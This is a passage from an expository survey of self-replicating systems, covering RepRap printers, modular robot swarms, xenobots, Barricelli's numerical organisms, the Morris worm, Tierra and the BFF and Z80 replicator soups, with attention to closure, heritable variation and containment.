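In 2004 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, proposed RepRap (short for "replicating rapid prototyper"), a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts. It melts a plastic thread and lays it down in thin layers. In May 2008 his team finished a machine whose plastic parts another RepRap had printed. Within minutes, the new machine printed a part for a third.

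Early RepRaps printed about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Including fasteners can lower the figure considerably. For example, a printer with 80 printed parts, 80 bought parts and 240 fasteners would make 50 per cent of its parts without counting the fasteners, but only 20 per cent with them. Counting by cost would give a lower figure still, because motors cost more than plastic brackets.

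People buy the rest of the printer's parts: steel rods, bearings, belts, motors, a heated nozzle, a power supply, electronics and the plastic thread. Then they assemble everything, which takes a beginner days. So the printer is almost the reverse of the Baltimore robot, which does all the assembly but makes no parts.

Bowyer did not mind relying on people. He compared the arrangement to the one between flowers and bees, because the printer provides useful goods and people help it to reproduce in return. It worked well for a while. In 2011 his team estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. Reaching that number from one machine takes just over twelve doublings, or one about every ten weeks. But not all the machines were true offspring, because many people made their first printer from wood or laser-cut plastic.

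The designs changed quickly. Bowyer's team put the files online under a free licence, and users altered them and posted their own versions. The first model, Darwin, had a box-shaped frame, and its successor, Mendel, had a lighter triangular one. In 2010 a Czech student, Josef Průša, simplified Mendel to make it quicker to print and easier to build, and his version became one of the most widely copied.

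Changes to the printer's design are heritable, as changes to a photocopied sheet are. The files are the description, people change them, and a popular change ends up in many later machines. Users usually wanted a cheap printer that worked, so selection didn't always favour more self-replication. Průša's 2012 design replaced much of the frame with a flat sheet of metal or wood, which was stiffer and simpler to put together but which the printer could not make. A design called Snappy used plastic parts that clip together and reached roughly 70 per cent self-replication, though it still needed bought motors and electronics.

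Errors can also pass from machine to machine without any change in the files. Early RepRaps often had printed pulleys, which determine how far the nozzle moves for each turn of the motor. If a pulley is 1 per cent too large, everything the printer makes comes out 1 per cent too wide in that direction, including the pulley for the next printer. In von Neumann's terms the fault is in A, the constructor, so a perfect description doesn't prevent it. Owners deal with this by printing a test cube, measuring it and correcting the settings.

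Ordinary factories eventually overtook self-copying as a way to make home printers. A printer takes many hours to make one set of plastic parts, while a factory mould makes a part in about a minute. Průša's company kept printing parts for its printers on hundreds of its own machines, but many of today's popular home printers come from companies that mould most of the plastic.

Jones and Straub suggest adding robot arms so that a printer could also do the assembly. They point out that a printer without arms can only make a copy small enough to fit inside its own printing area. A machine 50 cm wide that prints objects up to 20 cm wide would make a 20 cm copy, which would make an 8 cm copy, which would make one about 3 cm wide. Zuse had imagined workshops that were meant to shrink with each generation, but here the shrinking is a drawback.

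### Robots from a few standard parts

Living things are built from a small number of basic parts. Zyga reports that the Cornell group drew a comparison with proteins, which use only about 20 types of amino acid, though an organism may contain 10²⁰ of the molecules. Neil Gershenfeld's laboratory at MIT has spent years looking for a similarly small set of parts for machines.

His student Will Langford built a tiny walking motor in 2019 from five types of part, including rigid and flexible pieces, a coil and a magnet. Closure is easier to think about with a kit like this, because a robot made only from it would need five kinds of part instead of the perhaps one thousand that the lunar factory would have needed. But a coil and a magnet cannot run a program, so a robot that controls itself would need at least one more type, which would be the hardest to make.

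In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues in the same laboratory use larger building blocks, called voxels, that carry power and data. A robot is a short chain of voxels that moves like an inchworm over the structure it is building. It can add voxels to the structure or assemble another robot, including a bigger one. Much of the work on how large groups would cooperate took place in simulation, and Gershenfeld said at the time that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

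These robots would replicate to finish a job sooner, so at some point they should stop replicating. Suppose a robot places one voxel a minute, a new robot takes ten voxels to build, and the job takes 1,000.

| Robots built before starting | Minutes spent copying | Minutes spent on the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| 16 | 40 | 63 | 103 |
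| 64 | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| 128 | 70 | 8 | 78 |

After 64 robots, further copying takes more time than it saves. The practical limit would be lower, because 64 robots would get in each other's way and the 63 after the first would use up 630 voxels. A planner designed only to finish the job would therefore stop replication at some point, while Cookling's crabs had no such stopping rule. That stopping point would hold only as long as the job stayed the same size.

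### Growing is not replicating

*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues, describes robots made of bars that can lengthen and shorten and have magnets at both ends. Loose bars crawl and join into flat shapes, which can then fold into three-dimensional ones, such as a tetrahedron of six bars. In one test, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The robots can also drop a bar that has stopped working and take on another.

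The title suggests eating, and the robots do grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. A tetrahedron that absorbs a bar or replaces a dead one is still one robot. We can tell replication from growth and repair by counting the working robots before and after. If a robot takes a bar from another robot, the count may go down, as it did when one of Dneprov's crabs ate another.

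Wyder's group also had one robot help others fold into a tetrahedron. This comes closer to replication, because the result can be an extra robot of the same shape. The helper contributes little, however, since every bar already has its own motors, battery and processor.

Growth and repair may well be more useful than replication. Lipson suggested in 2005 that a robot on Mars could carry spare cubes and replace its own faulty ones. Zykov imagined a spacecraft with cubes stored in its empty corners, where one or two robots could assemble them into whatever an emergency required. In both cases the robots depend on modules from Earth, but this isn't a problem because the mission carries them as cargo.

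### Chips, motors and batteries

All these machines depend on bought electronics. Processors are the vitamin part here, as they were in the lunar factory, and Jones and Straub write that the stock of them may limit how many robots a group can build. The chip in Griffith's tiles stores 8 kilobytes of program, which is tiny by today's standards, but making it takes extremely pure silicon, a dust-free building, and tools that contain chips themselves and draw patterns far finer than a plastic printer can.

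A replicator could use something cruder. The Baltimore group planned control circuits made from separate transistors, and in 2003 its students were assigned to build a robot arm that could copy its own Lego-mounted circuit and a program of 10 to 100 bits. Crude storage quickly gets bulky, though. Storing Griffith's 8 kilobytes in relays, one per bit, would take 65,536 relays, which at 10 grams each would weigh about 650 kg. The tile itself weighs 26 grams. Punched tape would be lighter, and simpler rules would need less storage, but Griffith's plastic tiles, which used only six states and no chip, barely worked.

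Motors are easier, because a small workshop can make one. They are still hard to print, because copper, insulation, iron and usually permanent magnets must sit very close together without touching in the wrong places. Even the latches in Griffith's tiles needed electromagnets with 700 turns of wire about as thick as a hair, plus magnets from a supplier. Experimenters have printed motor parts, including some intended for lunar factories, but a machine that prints, winds and assembles all its own motors would need a lot of extra equipment, which it would also have to copy.

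A battery needs several different chemicals in thin layers, sealed against air and moisture. Griffith's batteries largely determined the size of his tiles. Each held enough energy to keep one latch open for about an hour and a half, so he made the latches lock when the power was off. Batteries are the easiest of the three to do without, if somebody provides a powered table or a mains socket. The Cornell cubes draw their power from a table, so they can't leave it.

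Like NASA's lunar team, Chirikjian would have a space factory import its computers, and he considers this dependence a safeguard. How well it works depends on who sells the missing part. Hundreds of shops sell motors and control boards for a RepRap to anyone, so no single supplier could have stopped its spread.

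## Xenobots: cell clusters that gather cells into new clusters

Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells, about a millimetre across or smaller, that researchers build to move in a particular way. They are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard, a team of biologists and computer scientists, made the first ones in 2020. In 2021 they reported that some xenobots could push loose cells together into new xenobots. Modular robots that assemble copies of themselves need ready-made motors, chips and batteries, but frog embryo cells can grow their own motors and carry their own fuel and genetic instructions.

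### Twelve clusters in a dish

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) cut small pieces of tissue that would normally become skin from day-old frog embryos and kept them in weak salt water. Each piece rounds into a ball of about 3,000 cells and within about five days grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that sweep mucus across the skin of a tadpole. The cilia make the ball swim, usually along a spiral path. It lives only on nutrients the mother frog stored in the egg, and falls apart after 10 to 14 days.

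One round of replication goes like this:

1. The researchers separate the cells of other embryos and scatter about 60,000 of them in a dish 60 mm wide.
2. They put 12 adult balls in the middle and leave the dish in the dark for 20 hours. They keep it still and switch off the lights because even a lamp's heat would stir the water.
3. The balls blunder about and push loose cells into piles, where the cells stick together.
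4. The researchers move the piles to a clean dish. Over about five days, a pile of at least 50 cells can grow cilia and start to swim.
5. They put the 12 largest offspring among fresh loose cells, and the next round begins.

Each round takes about a week. When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without swimmers, no offspring formed, so the swimmers cause the new clusters.

The plain balls stopped replicating after one generation of offspring in four of five trials, and after two in the fifth. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. A pile of 50 cells has a sixtieth as many cells as its parent and would be about a quarter as wide.

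### The search for a better shape

The team then used a computer to look for a body shape that would keep the process going longer. The program was an evolutionary algorithm, similar to the one that designed some of the Cornell cube robots:

1. It generates 16 random shapes.
2. It puts nine copies of one shape in a simulated dish with 1,262 loose cells.
3. If the swimmers make a big enough pile, the pile becomes an offspring and moves to a fresh simulated dish.
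4. When no pile is big enough, the shape gets a score, which is mainly the number of generations it achieved.
5. After scoring all 16, the program makes an altered copy of each, adds one new random shape, scores the newcomers and cuts the list back to 16.

In the simulation, a pile counted only if it reached two-thirds the size of a simulated ball, a stricter standard than in the dish. The team wanted a hard test that few random shapes would pass.

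The team ran 49 searches of 48 hours each. Brown (2021), in *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, a university press release, says the team tested billions of shapes. Blackiston told Benjamin (2021), in *OK, what's up with these self-replicating 'living robots'?*, that it tested many thousands. Testing even one billion in those 49 searches would have meant about 118 shapes a second, so Blackiston's figure is easier to believe.

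The best shape the team could build was a thick C with a narrow mouth, which most people compare to Pac-Man. Kriegman said in the press release that no human engineer would have come up with it. Blackiston found it obvious in hindsight, because a snow plough works in much the same way.

Making a C takes skilled handwork. Blackiston's method was to flatten a young ball under a light weight for three hours, wait a day, and then carve it with a hot wire and hand-sharpened forceps. These were the results in the dish:

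| Starting shape | Loose cells per mm² | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Ball (four trials) | 25 or more | 1 each |
| Ball | 150 | 2 |
| C | 61 | 2, then a fungal infection ended the trial |
| C | 61 | 3 |
| C | 91 | 4 |

(Some accounts give three and five as the records for the two shapes, apparently because they count the original clusters.)

The average rose by 150 per cent, from 1.2 generations to 3. Kriegman and colleagues call this an increase of 250 per cent, but 250 per cent is the ratio of the new figure to the old. They also report that the C shape increased the width of the offspring by 149 per cent. If that figure is also a ratio, the offspring were about one and a half times as wide and had about three times the volume.

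There were only eight trials, and the longest run in each group was also the one with the most crowded cells. But crowding is probably not the whole explanation, because tripling the cell density did not make the balls' offspring noticeably larger.

The C-shaped parents had ball-shaped offspring, so from the second round on, the swimmers in both groups were ordinary balls. The C shape could only help by giving the first generation a better start. Consistent with this, the larger the first offspring were across all eight trials, the more generations followed.

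### What happened only on the computer

The team tried several other ideas only in simulation. Walls on the dish floor guided plain balls so that they made more generations. In a cluttered dish where balls got stuck, the program found bodies that rode above the clutter and could still make piles.

The most ambitious simulation tested whether the swimmers could do useful work. The team added batteries, tiny lamps and sticky wires to the dish, and swimmers that bumped into the wires sometimes completed a circuit by accident. After each round, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes with more cells and parts. After 50 rounds, the swimmers had lit 5,024 lamps. The total grew with the square of the time, slower than the exponential growth the team had hoped replicators could provide.

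Each dish held four lamps, so a robot arm that completed one dish a round would have lit 200 lamps in the same time, and 26 arms would have lit more than the swimmers did. Replicators would eventually overtake any fixed number of arms, but only if they kept replicating, and no line of real xenobots got past four generations.

### Herding or replicating?

John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, denied that the xenobots were replicating. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reports his objection that they do not make true copies of themselves. He thought the team had instead found a good way to get moving clusters to sweep other cells into smaller clusters.

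Some developmental biologists had a related complaint, that "xenobot" was a new name for an old preparation. They had long called the piece of embryo that becomes a ball an "animal cap", and had known for decades that it grows cilia and moves. In *Biological Robots* (2022), Blackiston, Kriegman and their colleagues each answered the critics separately. Blackiston agreed that the simplest xenobots are animal caps and said he claimed no discovery about how they move. He defended the word "robot" because the team also builds shapes and combinations of tissue that no embryo produces, and designs them for a purpose.

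The critics are right that the parent contributes little, since it only pushes loose cells into contact. Those cells already contain stored food and the complete frog genome, which gives them the means to stick together and grow cilia, so this is close to trivial replication.

This is also an inefficient way to make xenobots. The researchers prepared each batch of loose cells from 30 embryos. If they had left the piece from each embryo whole, they would have had about 30 full-sized swimmers without using any parents.

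Kriegman and colleagues argued that xenobots reproduce differently from all known plants and animals, which grow offspring in or on their own bodies and then split, bud or give birth. Some molecules copy themselves by assembling material from outside, but nobody had seen whole cells or organisms do this before. Xenobots do it by moving, which is why the process is called "kinematic" self-replication. Blackiston also pointed out to Science News, in *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021), that parents normally give their offspring some of their own material. Xenobots instead build theirs entirely from loose cells.

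Blackiston told Benjamin that he and his coauthors chose the word "replicate" because "reproduce" has too many biological conditions attached. He also said that nothing passes from one generation to the next. The press release nevertheless used "reproduce" in its headline.

Whether the word "replicate" fits depends on the trial. In four of the five trials with spherical parents, the offspring swam but produced no offspring of their own, so they failed the lunar factory team's "fertility test". Offspring in the fifth trial and in all three trials with C-shaped parents passed, but reproduction stopped after a few generations.

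Kriegman and colleagues found no clear counterpart in a xenobot to any of the units of von Neumann's machine, or to its description. Bongard presented this as a strength in *Biological Robots*. A xenobot's shape determines how it moves and whether it makes piles, so in his phrase "the shape is the tape". But von Neumann's machine copies its tape for its offspring, whereas a C-shaped xenobot does not pass on its shape. The genome is a better candidate for the description, but the parent does not copy that either, because the offspring get their DNA from the embryos that supplied the loose cells.

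Xenobots have no heritable variation, because none of a parent's cells end up in its offspring. If a mutation made one xenobot a faster swimmer, its offspring would not have the mutation. Even choosing the 12 largest offspring to start every new round did not stop the decline in size.

### Why they cannot spread, for now

The team argues that xenobots are safe mainly because they need a supply of loose cells to replicate. Blackiston told Benjamin that they could replicate outside a dish only if a waterway were full of loose frog stem cells. He added that frogs do shed some living skin cells, and that these cause no trouble. In the press release, Bongard said that the xenobots were easy to destroy and entirely confined to a laboratory, and that pandemics, pollution and climate change worried him more. Levin argued in *Biological Robots* that xenobots are much easier to contain than engineered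 bacteria, which can multiply in the wild.

The point about cells is strong because a xenobot cannot turn pond weed or a dead fish into frog embryo cells, so it has much less closure than Dneprov's crabs. Kriegman and colleagues suggest that frogs could provide a growing supply, since one female can lay thousands of eggs a day and her daughters can lay more. But the frogs would then be doing the replication that matters, and somebody would have to keep them and take their embryos apart.

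Xenobots' short lifespan is a weaker safeguard. Levin told Pioneer Works that the team knows how to feed them, and that with food they might have the energy to keep making piles indefinitely. Feeding them would not help them find more cells, but it would remove one of the limits people cite when they call xenobots safe.

In *Xenobots* (2021), a post mainly about the earlier kind, a scientist who runs a stem-cell blog objected that there was no evidence for the claim that xenobots are safer than ordinary machines. A patient's immune system, for example, would probably treat them as foreign. The scientist also wrote that xenobots could harm the environment if they ever began to reproduce on their own.

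Coghlan and Leins (2021) brought up grey goo in *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons*, an article for The Conversation. They thought later xenobots might be too dangerous to study, but that current ones were not. They wrote that international treaties already ban hostile uses, but that the rules for everything else are less clear because the work falls between biology, robotics and artificial intelligence. Blackiston answered that American institutions and governments already oversee work with living cells. That oversight covers the handling and disposal of tissue, which is enough for a xenobot that cannot survive outside the laboratory. It would be less adequate for one designed to be released into a river, as he hopes some eventually will be.

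In a commentary excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, the author warns that anything that evolves by natural selection is hard to control, and sees value in living machines that do one job and then die. Xenobots already fit that description, since they inherit nothing and soon die. A version that passed some of its own cells to its offspring would be a more convincing replicator, but also more worrying.

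### After 2021

Kirstin Petersen, a roboticist at Cornell who was not on the team, told Science News that robots able to copy themselves were an important step towards systems that run without people. The xenobots were far from that, because people had to prepare the cells, separate the generations and change the water. Blackiston called their replication "a fragile process" in 2022, and Kriegman wrote that xenobots could not yet solve any problems. He thought the most pressing ethical concern was arguably the carbon footprint of the simulations.

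Levin's laboratory later made "anthrobots", each grown from a single human cell taken from an adult's windpipe. According to Scientific American, they measure between 30 and 500 micrometres and can survive for up to two months. They do not reproduce, which the Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells* presents as a safety feature. The old complaint about animal caps also applies to anthrobots, because researchers had been growing similar clumps of lung tissue since the early 2010s.

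Replication by gathering parts has meanwhile returned to robotics. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the xenobots as a biological precedent for a robot that collects loose modules, which fold into a second robot and break away. Like the xenobots, the parent robot keeps all its own parts. But a person steers it to every module, and the group has not yet tested whether the second robot can make a third.

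## Programs that copy themselves: Barricelli's numbers, the Morris worm and Tierra

Software is much easier to replicate than wooden blocks, robots or clusters of frog cells, because a computer supplies nearly everything that copying requires. The parts are memory cells, which already exist and only have to change state. The mains provides the energy, and the processor has built-in instructions for moving data. The Z80, a processor in many home computers of the 1980s, can copy a block of memory with one instruction, so a program that uses it needs only a few bytes to copy itself.

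A program in memory is also its own description. The processor executes it as instructions, and the program can copy those instructions byte by byte without interpreting them. These are von Neumann's two uses of a description, but a program needs no constructor because a copy of its description is already a working program.

Much of this is close to trivial replication. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case, in which a single byte copies itself into the program next to it. Unlike the fuse robots, though, software needs no extra mechanism for heritable variation, because if a byte changes, the program's copies will contain the change.

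### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, who was born in Rome and lectured in physics in Oslo, believed that genes descend from independent, virus-like organisms that joined together, a theory known as symbiogenesis. He first tested it by hand on graph paper. In January 1953 he joined von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Taylor and Dorin recount that he used the computer there at night when it was free from defence work. George Dyson, in *Barricelli’s Universe*, dates the start of one experiment to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953. Barricelli took its starting numbers from a shuffled deck of playing cards.

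Barricelli's world was a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. A rule determined the next row from the current one. Under the first rule he tried, a 3 stayed in place and put another 3 three squares to its right, while a −3 did the same to its left. When two numbers landed in the same square, a new number replaced them. The numbers could therefore copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. But in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

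He then changed the rule so that a number could multiply only with help from a different number:

1. A number moves instead of copying itself. A 5 moves five squares to the right, and a −3 moves three to the left.
2. If it lands directly below a different number, that number acts as a helper. The moving number gets a second copy, and the helper's value determines how far the copy is from the square where the moving number started. If the copy also lands below a different number, the same thing happens again.
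3. If two different numbers land in the same square, the square stays empty. If they are equal, one of them remains.

A number on its own moves along for ever without multiplying. But when Barricelli filled a row with 5s, 1s and −3s, they settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern: 5, −3, 1, −3, a gap, −3, 1 and another gap. Here is what one copy of that pattern does in an empty row:

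```
step 0    .  .  .  .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
step 1    .  .  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  .  .  .  .  .
step 2    5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5 -3  1 -3  . -3  1  .  5  .  . -3
```

At step 0 there is only one 5. It moves five squares to the right and lands below a −3, so a second 5 appears three squares to the left of where the first one started. After two steps there are two complete patterns and the beginnings of a third.

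Barricelli's rule, like Fredkin's, does the copying, but it copies only numbers with suitable neighbours, so a pattern's arrangement determines whether it multiplies. Patterns can also pass on differences. When Barricelli let 9, −11, 1, −7 meet 5, −11, 1, −3, they produced 5, −11, 1, −7, which has the −7 from the first parent and the 5 from the second.

Von Neumann had wanted to build a self-replicator from parts that could not copy themselves, whereas Barricelli assumed simple replicators and asked how they could become complicated.

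### Parasites and stagnation

The Princeton experiments used rows of 512 squares, with the ends joined to make a ring. Barricelli added rules that put a new number in some of the squares where different numbers collided, so the patterns could mutate.

Parasites soon appeared. One six-square pattern lost its numbers one by one when alone, but next to a simpler pattern it copied itself normally and gradually destroyed this host. Many experiments ended when a parasite killed all its hosts and then died out too.

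The other problem was that evolution stopped. Within a few hundred generations, one primitive pattern usually filled the ring. Identical neighbours caused no collisions that could produce new numbers, so nothing changed after that. Changing the mutation rules often led only to a different final pattern or to permanent disorder.

Barricelli restarted evolution by using different mutation rules in different parts of the ring. He also ran several rings at once and swapped 50 to 100 numbers between two of them every 200 or 500 generations. With these changes, the experiments continued for more than 5,000 generations. In one test, a pattern from generation 5,000 wiped out a pattern from generation 1,800 within 27 generations.

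Barricelli admitted he did not fully understand why this worked. Later attempts usually failed unless he used the same combination of rules. The patterns had also improved only at holding squares in that particular ring. In 1959 and 1960 he made colliding patterns play a simple board game for the disputed square. According to Taylor and Dorin, play improved in several runs, but not consistently, and in one run a parasite stopped the improvement.

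Barricelli published his first results in Italian in 1954, in a journal that closed ten years later. *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli’s “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”* (Taylor and Bianchi, 2026) accompanies an English translation of the paper. Taylor and Bianchi believe it was the first publication on evolution experiments in a computer, and that it would have greatly influenced artificial life research in the 1980s if more people had known about it.

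### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network, whereas Barricelli's numbers could not leave the Princeton computer. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). Morris wanted it to spread without attracting attention, and it did not destroy files.

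One copy per computer was enough, so the worm checked whether a computer already had one. Morris worried that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he made the worm install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was yes.

He had underestimated how often the copies would contact the same computers. Suppose that every computer the worm can enter already has one copy. If the check always worked, the number of copies would stop growing. If it fails one time in seven, each copy adds one more on average by the time it has contacted seven computers, so the number of copies doubles. After four such rounds, there would be 16 copies per computer. The check made this growth seven times slower but set no limit on it.

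The copies shared each computer's processor and memory with its ordinary work, and enough of them almost stopped the computer. *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley, describes administrators finding dozens or hundreds of mysterious processes the next morning. New ones appeared faster than the administrators could stop them. Restarting a computer cleared it, but within minutes new copies from neighbouring computers overloaded it again. Bud had a similar problem on Dneprov's island, where other crabs turned the ones he disabled into new crabs.

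Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. The usual figure is 6,000. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that it came from guessing that the network had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found about 2,000 affected computers within fifteen hours. Spafford's earlier article, *The Internet Worm*, gives the total only as "thousands", and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

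### How people stopped it

Morris tried to stop the worm on the first night, whereas Cookling never sent his switch-off code to the crabs. Morris asked a friend to send an anonymous message explaining how to block the worm, but the worm had helped to clog the network, and the message arrived too late to be useful.

Some administrators disconnected their computers from the network, which kept new copies out but also blocked emails about the cure. Meanwhile, teams at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart to see how it worked. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) gives MIT's account. Once administrators installed the fixes and restarted their computers, the worm could not return. They removed it from most computers within two or three days.

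The cure worked by changing the supplied environment. The worm could run on only two families of computer, and it depended on particular faults in their software. It had no heritable variation that could have helped it find other faults, so a correction that kept out one copy kept out all of them. The Berkeley and MIT teams could therefore apply what they learned from one copy to every other, unlike Cookling, whose knowledge of his crabs went out of date as they evolved.

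A court convicted Morris in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that did evolve. In 1991 he published an account of Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory he had seeded with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. He called this program the ancestor. It copies itself like this:

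1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, and works out its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It separates from the copy, which starts running as a program of its own.

The ancestor then returns to the second step and makes another copy. 48 of its 80 instructions only form twelve markers of four instructions each (Ray 1995). A program uses these markers to find where its parts begin and end. The other 32 instructions carry out the replication.

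Tierra gives each program a turn on the simulated processor, and occasionally flips a random bit in memory. When the memory is full, a routine called the reaper deletes old and faulty programs to make room. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and shorter programs have less to copy.

In one overnight run of more than 1,500 generations, programs that could copy themselves unaided shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, reports that the smallest program could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The largest program had over 23,000 instructions.

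Some programs became shorter by losing their copying code. A program searches nearby memory for a marker, and the search can end in a neighbour's code. One of Ray's parasites had only 45 instructions and no copying procedure, so it ran a neighbour's. The neighbour lost nothing directly, but the parasite had less to copy, so it multiplied faster and took up space. Parasites could not replace their hosts completely because they needed the hosts' code to copy themselves.

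Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread, including one with 79 instructions. A changed marker can be enough to make a host resistant, since a parasite that searches for the old marker will not find the new one. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

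| Program | Instructions | Whose copying code it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Its own |
| Parasite | 45 | A neighbour's |
| Resistant host | 79 | Its own |
| Shortest independent program | 22 | Its own |

Ray had written only the ancestor, and he told the magazine that he had not expected so many types. Barricelli had seen parasites nearly forty years earlier, but Tierra showed more clearly how they worked, because anyone could read their instructions.

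### Why the programs stayed in Tierra

The programs could not spread as the Morris worm did, because they ran only on Ray's simulated processor, whose instructions no real chip used. To the real computer, a Tierran program was data for the simulator to read, much like the text in a word processor. A mutation could replace one Tierran instruction with another, but it could not turn the program into code that a real processor could run.

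The simulated processor also made evolution easier. Most random changes to ordinary machine code break it, as Fred Stahl had found in 1960. Ray used a small set of instructions, and markers instead of numerical addresses, so that more of the altered programs would still work. Programs shrank fastest when a mutation affected about one in four of them per generation, but at higher rates the whole population sometimes died out.

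This kind of containment is stronger than a generation counter, because no single copying error can remove it. But it fails if a fault in the simulator lets a program alter the computer outside it, or if people rewrite the programs for real machines.

### Why the novelty runs out

Ray deliberately gave Tierra no goals. He thought simulations with goals set in advance were "dead ended, not alive", while freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of. Tierra's programs did this at first, but after parasites, resistant hosts and a few forms of cooperation had evolved, Tierra produced mostly variations on what it already had.

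This probably happened because the programs competed only for memory and processor time, and shorter or more efficient copying code was the main way to get more of either. The 22-instruction program was very good at copying itself, but it had almost no spare code that could change without stopping reproduction. Sayama's evolving loops shrank for similar reasons.

In Avida, which other researchers developed from Tierra in the 1990s, a program that performs certain logical operations gets more processor time, so it can copy itself faster. Richard Lenski and his colleagues reported in 2003 that the most difficult of these operations evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the most difficult. The simpler operations evidently served as stepping stones. But once a population can perform all the rewarded operations, it gains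 no further reward for becoming more complicated.

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. It was the main subject of Taylor's thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), which introduced a system related to Tierra. Researchers still have not achieved it and do not even agree on how to measure it. A population may keep changing forever without producing anything an observer would call new. The usual model is life on Earth, where living things constantly create opportunities for one another. A tree provides food for insects, which provide food for birds. Tierra's parasites had a similar effect, but the chain was short.

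### Replicators from random code

Ray and the developers of Avida started with replicators that people had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted to know whether replicators would appear without an ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has only ten instructions, and most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. The experiment repeats these steps:

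1. Choose two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as one program of 128 bytes, which can overwrite any part of itself.
3. Stop it after a fixed number of steps if it has not already finished.
4. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.

The experiment has no goal or reward. But if the first program happens to copy itself over the second, both halves are replicators, and each can copy itself over its next partner. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

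The replicators were rarely there from the start. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only 0.3 per cent showed a takeover. Adding one handwritten replicator raised this to 22 per cent, so even a working replicator usually disappeared before it could spread. About half of the runs still produced a takeover with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, so random mutation was not essential. The team concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

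How often replicators take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows the one-byte replicator, they took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the team never saw a takeover. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language reduced this only to 25. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Other sequences may also work, but it would take an enormous number of them to make up for those odds.

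Earlier researchers had also found replicators without designing them. Cotler and colleagues mention John Koza, who found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search. In 2026 some of the *Computational Life* team asked again whether random search might be enough to produce replicators.

### Finding a replicator and spreading it

A takeover shows that a replicator has spread, but not when the first one appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, therefore built a detector that tests individual programs. It runs each program beside random bytes, runs the resulting copy in the same way, and checks whether the copying still works after five rounds. They used it to compare pairing with simply generating random programs:

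| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairing programs in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that pairing produces | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so it makes it easier to copy a byte to the matching position in the other program. The last method is about 53 times as fast as pairing. (The paper gives a factor of about 25, apparently because it compares programs with pairings, each of which produces two programs.)

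Pairing beats completely random bytes by a factor of about six, but its advantage seems to come from filling the soup with a better mixture of bytes. A person who knows the language can easily choose an even better one. Gradual mutation with a well-chosen mixture also found replicators faster than pairing did. These results weaken the 2024 conclusion about how replicators arise. Replicators still need pairing to spread, because a program can overwrite another only when the two are paired.

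Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to form from smaller pieces that earlier copying assembled. They cancelled any pairing that built up pieces in this way beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, sometimes more slowly, but they did not take over.

### Giving the replicators work

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined random starting programs with rewards like Avida's. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in Z80 processor instructions and run on a simulated Z80. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different formula to calculate. A program that got the right answers had a better chance of being paired with another, but it still had to copy itself.

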